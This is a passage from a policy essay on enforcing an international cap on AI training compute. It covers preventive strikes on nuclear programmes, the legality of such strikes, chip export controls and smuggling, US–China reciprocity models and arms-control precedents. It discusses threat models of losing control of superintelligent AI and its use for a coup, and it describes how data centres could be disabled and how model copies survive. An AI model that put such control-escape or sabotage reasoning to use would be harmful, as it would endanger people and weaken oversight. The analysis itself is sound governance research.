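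Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks. That charge is self-serving, but The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings both times. An American offer of $20 million for information about the programme gave Iran another reason to treat inspectors as possible spies. Under a compute cap, a government would likewise have reason to keep inspectors out if it expected their report to lead to an air strike.

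### Delay and determination

| Attack | What it damaged | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | One reactor | Disputed | Started a larger secret programme |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | One reactor | Apparently permanent | Did not rebuild |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Up to two years | Replaced them |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment and related sites | A few months to two years | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |
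| Iran, 2026 | Nuclear, military and government sites | Unknown | Kept inspectors out |

An attack can destroy equipment but also make a government more determined to replace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 10% chance each year of deciding to build a bomb. A strike makes this impossible for two years but raises the chance to 20% a year after that. For a little under four years, the strike makes it less likely that the state has gone ahead. After ten years, the chance is 83%, compared with 65% without the strike.

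Iran may be following this pattern. In March 2025 American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against doing so. i24NEWS (2026) reported that on 31 October 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the country was considering whether to keep its ban on nuclear weapons if hostilities resumed. He may have been bluffing to improve Iran's position in talks. Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran has not tested a bomb, but without inspectors neither side can show how close Iran is to having one.

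A delay might be worth more in AI than these cases suggest. If a dangerous training run is a month from completion, two extra years could be enough to negotiate a settlement or make progress on controlling the system. That time could also be wasted. The 2025 strikes did not lead to an agreement, and a wider war began eight months later.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise exceptions, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, usually citing the Caroline case. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed a steamer, the *Caroline*, that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence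 that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Some governments prefer a looser test for modern weapons, which asks whether the state has its last good chance to prevent a grave and probable attack, even if the attack is some way off. In December 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general rejected unilateral force against dangers that are not imminent. It said a government with good evidence of such a danger should take that evidence to the Security Council.

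The UN Security Council made its clearest statement on a preventive strike in resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June 1981. It condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors. The United States voted for the resolution partly because it contained no sanctions. Israel neither provided redress nor opened its sites.

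The Council did not condemn the raid on Syria or the 2025 strikes on Iran. Some lawyers see this as a sign that governments are coming to accept preventive force, but the evidence is weak because Syria denied having a reactor and the United States can veto any resolution against itself.

Even on the looser test, a forbidden training run is a poor fit for self-defence. MIRI most fears that a developer will lose control of its own system, and an accident isn't an armed attack. The plea of necessity fits better, since it sometimes excuses an unlawful act that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a foreign oil tanker wrecked outside British territorial waters, to burn off the oil, and no government protested. But necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state, and bombing a working data centre in a foreign country looks much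 more like aggression than bombing an abandoned ship does.

### When the target never signed

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Israel, India and Pakistan therefore did not break the NPT by building nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran, the countries whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States bombed, had all joined the NPT.

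Only parties to the MIRI draft promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. If a coalition member bombed a non-party's data centre, the non-party could claim self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and so could any ally that came to its aid. The law would probably be on their side in most cases.

A state injured by another's breach can take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the other state comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. Countermeasures must be proportionate, their effects should be reversible where possible, and the injured state must usually ask the violator to comply first. A non-party that has violated no other obligation is not a lawful target, because it has committed no breach. Sabotage that destroys equipment is hard to defend under these rules, and a group of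 legal experts who studied cyber operations agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force.

Enforcing states have much more freedom to withhold things they were never obliged to provide. They can usually end aid, deny visas or refuse to sell chips without breaking the law, though trade agreements may limit them.

A strike by one treaty party on another might be lawful if the target had consented in advance. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, but an assembly of all the members must make the decision. Article XII of the MIRI draft would leave the decision to one government.

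### Article XII applied to Iran

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for Protective Actions. Those cases show that governments take such actions, but not that they are allowed to. Scher and colleagues also cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, but the Security Council imposed those, so they are a precedent for collective action.

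Suppose a treaty with Article XII's rules had covered Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. Israel said it had new evidence that Iran was moving towards a bomb. The IAEA's director general said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Israel could still have acted, because the article does not require anyone else to agree with its judgement. The article also allows action earlier than Webster's Caroline test, which requires an attack to be imminent. Under Article XII, the target only has to be about to start forbidden work.

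The International Court of Justice has taken a stricter view of who judges necessity. In 2003, ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it held that the test was objective and left the attacking state no discretion. But the ruling came 11 years after Iran brought the case. A government that feared a training run would finish within a month could not wait for a court, so an objective test would mostly serve to assign blame afterwards.

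Article XII would make force a last resort, but both attacks on Iran interrupted negotiations. The attackers could argue that Iran was using the talks to gain time, and the exception for time-sensitive situations would make that a reasonable argument.

The bar on pretexts would be easy to apply to the 2026 war, because Trump announced regime change as an aim on the first day. Most cases would be less obvious, because a government can sincerely fear a rival's project and also want to overthrow the rival. The draft does not specify whether the second motive would disqualify it. Reviewers could avoid guessing at motives by comparing what the state attacked with the public statement of targets the draft requires. Cutting the power to a data centre would fit a statement about stopping a training run, while killing a head of state would be much harder to justify. A finding of pretext might still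 have no effect, since the United States could block a ruling against itself on the draft's council.

Iran also shows a problem with how a Protective Action would end. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran excluded the inspectors who could have certified that the danger was over. The acting state could still declare on its own that the threat was gone, much as Trump did in 2025 when he called the programme destroyed, but his declaration did not prevent the next war.

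### Data centres as targets

A large data centre is in some ways an easier target than Iran's enrichment plants. Iran built Fordow inside a mountain, while a site with hundreds of thousands of chips usually stands above ground. Such a site also needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, so an attacker might stop it by destroying a substation, with few casualties. It would contain no radioactive material to release. But a commercial site may serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers as well as the training run, and the host government may not know what a tenant is doing with rented chips.

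Unlike a reactor, a model can survive the destruction of the data center where it was trained. Developers save copies during training so that a hardware failure does not ruin the run. A copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, or perhaps ten times that with everything needed to resume training, and the drives would fit in a suitcase. If an attack destroyed 100,000 H100s on the twentieth day of a 29-day run to 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with a copy elsewhere could finish the run on 10,000 chips in about three months. Enforcers would have to find those chips too, which would be much harder to spot from the air.

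Once the training run is complete, bombing the data centre might slow the model's use, but the attackers would have to find every copy to eliminate it. Iran's uranium presents a smaller version of this problem. Inspectors have lost track of 440.9 kilograms, which is easy to move but, unlike a model, cannot be copied.

Some data centres are in countries with nuclear weapons. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping China's nuclear programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. An enforcing state that bombed a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear retaliation, a risk Israel did not face when it bombed Iraq and Syria.

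## Which states control the chip supply, and do they want the same thing?

A government can withhold chips from a suspected violator without entering its territory and before there is a trained model to copy. Few governments could do this, because few companies can make AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. By comparison, each dual-use good (one with both civilian and weapons uses) on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

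### Who makes what

Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the designs onto silicon using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with most control |
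|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American companies: the vast majority | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML: 100% | Netherlands, though Germany and the United States supply essential parts |
| Other tools and chemicals | Japanese companies: about 90% of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on wafers. American companies are strong in other tools | Japan, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC: about 90% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan |
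| Advanced packaging | TSMC: no alternative at a similar scale | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | South Korea, United States |
| Gallium | China: 99% of primary production | China |

The memory shares are Counterpoint Research's estimates for mid-2025 and have probably shifted since. The gallium figure is a US Geological Survey estimate for 2025, quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

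If a step in the supply chain has only one supplier, the government that controls that supplier can stop the whole chain. Taiwan, for example, could deny anyone new advanced chips even if every other government in the table objected. When a step has several suppliers, their governments need to act together, because any one of them can undermine a cutoff by letting its companies keep selling. If South Korea blocked memory sales to a violator's chip designers, Micron could fill some of the orders unless the United States stopped it.

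A ban on finished chips takes effect with the next shipment, but a ban on chip-making machines may take years to affect the chip supply, because factories can keep using the machines they have.

The United States also has some control over foreign companies. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software, including nearly every advanced chip. This means it can sometimes act without an ally's consent, though allies resent it.

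### What denial costs

For most enforcing states, denying chips is probably the cheapest measure stronger than a protest. When the United States began requiring licences for Nvidia's China sales in April 2025, the company took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By November 2026, the war with Iran had cost the Pentagon almost nine times as much, not counting deaths or lost oil. Refusing an export licence is also much less likely than an air strike to start a war.

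This makes C fairly low in the earlier decision rule. But D, denial's effect on the violation's chance of success, depends on how many chips the target already has. D could be close to one for a country with no chips and close to zero for a party that withdraws from the treaty with a full data centre. Denial therefore has to begin long before anyone detects a forbidden training run, when the case for it is weakest.

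### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The closest real test began on 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their customers, so the US government pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules. The three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

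The Netherlands had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. The new request covered older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which ASML had been selling there for years. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her government would not simply copy the American rules, and it restricted only the more advanced DUV models. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July but avoided naming China as the target. The Dutch rules followed in September.

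Chinese buyers used the delay to stockpile machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. A suspected violator could do the same if enforcing states spent months negotiating an embargo.

More than 300 DUV machines are in China, where manufacturers use them to make Huawei's AI chips, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). These machines need maintenance, so the Netherlands could still reduce Chinese production by stopping ASML from servicing them. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would end both sales and servicing, putting up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risks, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable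 between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

The Dutch have also experienced Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. Japan risks retaliation too. In 2024 Toyota privately warned Japanese officials, Bloomberg reported, that China might cut off minerals the company needed if Japan tightened its chip controls further.

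### Smuggled chips

In a 2025 piece for the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks.

Smugglers usually buy servers through companies in countries that face fewer restrictions. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. That December the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.

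Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to deny that chips were being diverted to China. On 1 December 2026 he admitted to House lawmakers that some American AI chips had been diverted there, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later he told a Senate committee that smuggled computers contained Nvidia's restricted chips, but maintained that the company had not knowingly sold to smugglers. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has developed software to help detect diverted hardware.

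Export controls can slow a rival's industry even if some chips get through, but a single cluster of smuggled chips could be enough to break a compute cap.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies have also rented chips that they could not legally buy. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing power to customers in China.

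In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule that requires exporters to have a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes.

The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the 40% rate used earlier, that many H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore break the MIRI cap without exceeding the rental limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a company might also rent from several unconnected data centres.

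The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the United States thinks the risk of diversion is higher there. American-headquartered buyers in those countries are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that exporters must report shipments to them monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

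This is the closest any government has come to enforcing limits on cloud computing. It shows that a supplier can set conditions on chips long after selling them, because a foreign data centre that starts serving Chinese customers may need a new American licence. However, the legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

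### American reversals

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times since 2022. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the earlier rules. The Trump administration restricted its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December the administration approved sales of the H200, which is much more powerful.

Officials reasoned that selling older chips would slow China's efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This is a serious argument, since each refusal to sell gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, which can weaken the leverage that comes from controlling the chip supply.

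The conditions of sale show that Washington wanted to protect its lead over China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a 25% tariff, testing in the United States, and a limit on shipments to China of half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. The last condition protects the American lead but does not limit the total, since China could buy twice as many chips if American companies did. In Grieco's terms, it addresses relative gains, whereas a compute cap would limit both countries.

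The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H200. It wanted them to use domestic chips, and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 chips together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 70 minutes and 10²⁶ in less than five days.

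On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but didn't explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. The remote-access rule had come out a day earlier, shortly after Huang resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for possible chip smuggling. The board reinstated him on 23 November. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, thinks the scandal prompted the rule. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, the same week, Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years.

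None of these decisions depended on whether anyone had crossed a compute threshold. An ally that follows American controls has to expect Washington to change them, perhaps after the ally's companies have given up their Chinese customers.

### China's counter-controls

China can also restrict supplies. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025 China restricted seven rare-earth elements, and it broadened those restrictions in October. China's controls helped push Washington into a trade truce.

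China has suspended the mineral ban until 27 January 2027, but the general licensing requirements and the ban on sales to American military users remain, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The additional rare-earth controls are paused until 10 January. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States persists with the remote-access rule.

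This raises C for anyone who withholds chips from China or its friends. Under a treaty, though, the same minerals could help with enforcement, because a coalition that included China could deny a violator both finished chips and some of the materials for making its own.

### What the other states would gain or lose

Most governments have said far more about getting chips than about capping training, so predicting their positions on a cap is partly guesswork. The MIRI draft would let them keep running existing models in monitored data centres, so suppliers and hosts would lose less than under a general ban on AI. They would still lose the demand from training ever larger models.

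**Taiwan** would gain protection from dangerous AI like everyone else, but it might lose some of its protection from China. In 2021 its president, Tsai Ing-wen, called its semiconductor industry a "silicon shield", because other countries have a strong interest in keeping the factories safe. Less demand for advanced chips might weaken that interest. The MIRI draft would also put TSMC's factories under a council on which China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, had a veto. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might not be able to sign the agreement. But Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections by the IAEA without being a member, which is a precedent for getting around this.

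**South Korea** earns a great deal from AI memory, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China. The factories need American permission to import certain tools, so both the United States and China could hurt the two companies. After the November rule, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. This suggests that these chipmakers can respond quickly to American pressure, but it is weak evidence that their governments agree with it.

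**Japan** and the **EU** both control essential equipment but depend on Chinese minerals and customers. The EU also wants to catch up in AI. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and one of these could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. A cap would stop the EU from using them for their most ambitious purpose, training very large models, but it would also prevent American companies from getting further ahead. The EU's agreement would not be enough, because the Netherlands decides on ASML's export licences.

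The **Gulf states** have money and energy but need American chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's Aramco has already trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap would require the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to give up part of an expensive national strategy, but both depend on the United States for protection as well as chips, so it could probably make them comply.

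Malaysia and its neighbours want the investment that data centres bring. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures would help enforce a cap, though American pressure may explain the requirement better than concern about ASI does. China objects that the American rule interferes with Chinese companies' business in other countries.

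**India** would have reason to see a cap as another treaty that lets the leading countries keep their advantage. It refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in the global South. India could be a valuable enforcer because goods can pass through it to countries under sanctions. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 high-end servers to Russia, some of which contained advanced AI chips.

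Russia has few chips to withhold and is already under sanctions. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. A cap on American and Chinese companies would help prevent a monopoly. But Russia could also gain from helping a violator, as it did from helping North Korea.

### Can a coalition restrain outsiders?

The states might not all need to agree. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could deter, detect and if necessary disrupt projects in countries that stay out. The coalition would reward members with supervised computing power and technical help. Outsiders could not buy chips or chip-making equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services.

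The argument is strong for countries that have few chips and cannot make their own. With 1,000 H100s, a government would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Smugglers could bring in more, but TSMC and the memory makers could track new chips from the factory onwards. Poorer countries might also gladly give up a frontier project they could never afford in return for access to the coalition's data centres.

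Denying chips to states outside the agreement depends on both China and the United States being inside it, as MIRI acknowledges. If the United States were outside, denying it chips would have little effect, because American firms already hold most of the world's AI computing power. China has much less. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI figure of 1.12 million frontier AI chips in China, out of 20.2 million worldwide. But if a tenth of China's chips performed like H100s and worked together, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days.

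China could replace some of the chips that other states withheld. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each did half the useful work of an H100, one year's production would be enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. China could also sell chips to other non-parties, and Huawei would have more customers as the coalition cut off more countries.

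MIRI points out that outsiders' chips would wear out and become obsolete, but this would help only slowly. A non-party with 100,000 H100s that lost 10% of them each year would have 59,000 after five years, so a run to 10²⁶ FLOP would take 49 days instead of 29. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year over the same period, the compute needed to match that run's capability would fall by a factor of 243, and the remaining chips could supply it in about five hours.

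The coalition would therefore have to slow research as well. MIRI proposes that members forbid their citizens to fund, teach or join banned research anywhere. It admits that a few researchers who moved to a non-party could make a large difference, and that progress there might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. It expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to get that far. This estimate may be too optimistic, since Barnett found that many innovations need very few chips.

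MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to countries that pursue forbidden technology. Neither example is very reassuring, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The best reason to expect a better result with chips is that they are scarcer than uranium and harder to make.

That advantage will shrink if China develops its own supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. If China joined the coalition before the machines worked, its new factories would come under the same monitoring as TSMC's. If it stayed out until then, the Netherlands and Taiwan could no longer cut off the supply on their own.

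## Could the United States and China enforce a cap against each other?

Withholding chips is a weak penalty between the United States and China, because American companies already hold most of the world's AI chips and China is learning to make its own. The two would have to rely mainly on reciprocity: each would keep to the cap because the other would otherwise abandon it. This can work without a court, council or vote, as long as each government can see what the other is doing and fears a renewed race more than it hopes to win one.

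### When reciprocity works

Game theorists model reciprocity as a game that two players repeat indefinitely. Let R be what each side gets per year while both keep the cap, T what a violator gets in the year it cheats, and P what each gets per year once both are racing. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If one violation ends the agreement for good, a government does better by keeping the cap when

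R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 10 from breaking the cap while the other keeps it, 4 when both keep it and 1 when both break it. It then keeps the cap if it cares about next year at least two-thirds as much as this year (δ of at least 0.67).

However, the threat of a new race deters the United States less than China, because China has far fewer chips. If the United States' payoff from a new race (P) is 3 instead of 1, the weight it must place on future payoffs (δ) to keep to the cap rises from 0.67 to 0.86.

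The formula also assumes that the cheated side can still make the violator worse off next year. Suppose there is a probability w that the violation produces a lead the other side can never reverse, worth M to the violator in every later year. The condition becomes

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[wM + (1 − w)P]

If M is 10 and the other payoffs keep their original values, a government with a δ of 0.9 breaks the cap once w exceeds 26%. As δ approaches 1, this limit rises only to 33%. Above 33%, a government breaks the cap however patient it is, because a more patient government also puts more weight on a permanent lead.

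All this assumes that the violator can control what it builds. If half of all decisive leads ended in a loss of control that the government scored at −100, M would average −45, and a government with a δ of 0.9 would never gain by cheating. The most important number in the model may therefore be how likely a government thinks it is that ASI can be controlled, and inspectors can't check what a government believes.

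### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments have good reason to be pessimistic about a race. They start from two assumptions that advocates of an American race already make: that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. In their view, these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous in three ways.

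- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it finishes.
- A system able to overwhelm every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would probably also have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country, and could stage a coup.

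A government therefore does best when nobody builds ASI. The payoffs below, which follow Katzke and Futerman's illustration, are those of one state.

| This state's choice | If the other state holds back | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The United States and China may face a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by holding back if its rival holds back and racing if its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do best by racing whatever its rival did. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and the states end up in a race only if each expects the other to race.

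With these payoffs, the two sides would not need much trust. If q is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 1 + q, so holding back is better whenever q exceeds 11%. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, q would have to exceed 50%. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A president whose advisers promise that they can control ASI might well value racing alone that highly.

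Katzke and Futerman show how a government could choose to race anyway. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese ASI as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. Verification could change that decision, because the United States would prefer to wait if monitoring lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build ASI to below 10%.

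They criticize racing using its supporters' own assumptions, which they don't try to prove. A government that expects AI to bring gradual advantages, more like electricity than the atomic bomb, has no reason to fear a sudden defeat, but it also has less reason to stop racing. It would see the cap as a restriction on ordinary economic competition.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that even rivals that both want restraint may be unable to monitor it safely. A state needs enough access to be confident that its rival is complying, but it can also use that access to learn where to strike. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would catch cheating and still leave the inspected state secure, and often no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great-power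 competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Together these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

How serious the problem is for AI depends partly on whether inspectors can tell forbidden work from permitted work. Daley, in War on the Rocks, borrows a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are large, fixed and unlike anything civilian, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in plants that may hold unrelated trade secrets. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between the two. Katzke and Futerman place an ASI project near the silo end, because they expect it to look different from civilian AI and to be separate from the wider economy.

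Whether the United States and China could enforce a cap against each other probably depends largely on its level. A cap far above the largest training run so far would be easier to enforce, because breaking it would require a conspicuous site. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the compute used to train models that companies already sell, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary commercial data centres, where they would also see a great deal of private business unrelated to the cap.

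Daley adds that better inspection techniques cannot remove a leading country's reason to refuse monitoring. If a large lead in AI would last, that country would give up its advantage by accepting monitoring, while a country that is behind has every reason to welcome it.

### The naval ratios of 1922

Rivals have limited their arms before, and on unequal terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%.

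Japan had reasons to accept. It was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy, and the United States could easily outbuild it in an open race. The Americans and British also promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan's fleet the strongest in its own waters. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took several years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, so each navy would have had time to respond to cheating.

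The bargain weakened as the American threat to outbuild Japan became less credible. For most of the 1920s and early 1930s, Congress paid for fewer ships than the treaties allowed. Japanese officers who resented the ratio pushed its supporters out of the navy's leadership, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The United States then began building on a large scale, and in July 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the fleet. This retaliation came too late to keep Japan in the treaty, and it gave Japan a reason to go to war before the new ships were finished.

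A compute cap would offer the leader less than the naval ratios did, because it sets the same limit for everyone. The United States would keep its existing models and its larger stock of chips, but it could no longer use those chips to widen its lead. A training run can also finish in days, whereas Japan's first new battleship took four years to build.

### Two nuclear treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side wanted the other's missiles gone, because American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes and Soviet missiles threatened all of western Europe. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and for 13 years each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

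By 2007 President Putin was complaining that Russia's neighbours could have missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned Russia from having. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

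Reciprocity failed here because the penalty for cheating was the end of a treaty that Russia no longer valued much. The United States was losing interest in the treaty too, partly because China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the range it banned. If the United States and China capped their own training while a third country caught up, both might lose interest in the cap for the same reason.

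New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia refused to let inspections resume in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two countries reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. When Trump met Putin and Xi in November, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

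During the three years without inspections, both governments apparently stayed close to the limits. Neither had much to gain by exceeding them. A few hundred extra warheads would not have let one side destroy the other's submarines, and satellites would have shown any large expansion. In the formula, w was close to zero. Daley argues that some nuclear agreements rest on each side accepting that it is vulnerable to the other, and that an AI race that could end in a lasting monopoly offers no such basis.

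### Threatening to sabotage each other's projects

If resuming the race would punish a violation too slowly, a government could instead threaten to wreck its rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

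The argument has four premises:

1. A rival's ASI would be an intolerable threat, whether the rival controlled it or not.
2. States can see a serious ASI project coming, through spies, hacking and satellites.
3. Such a project is easy to damage.
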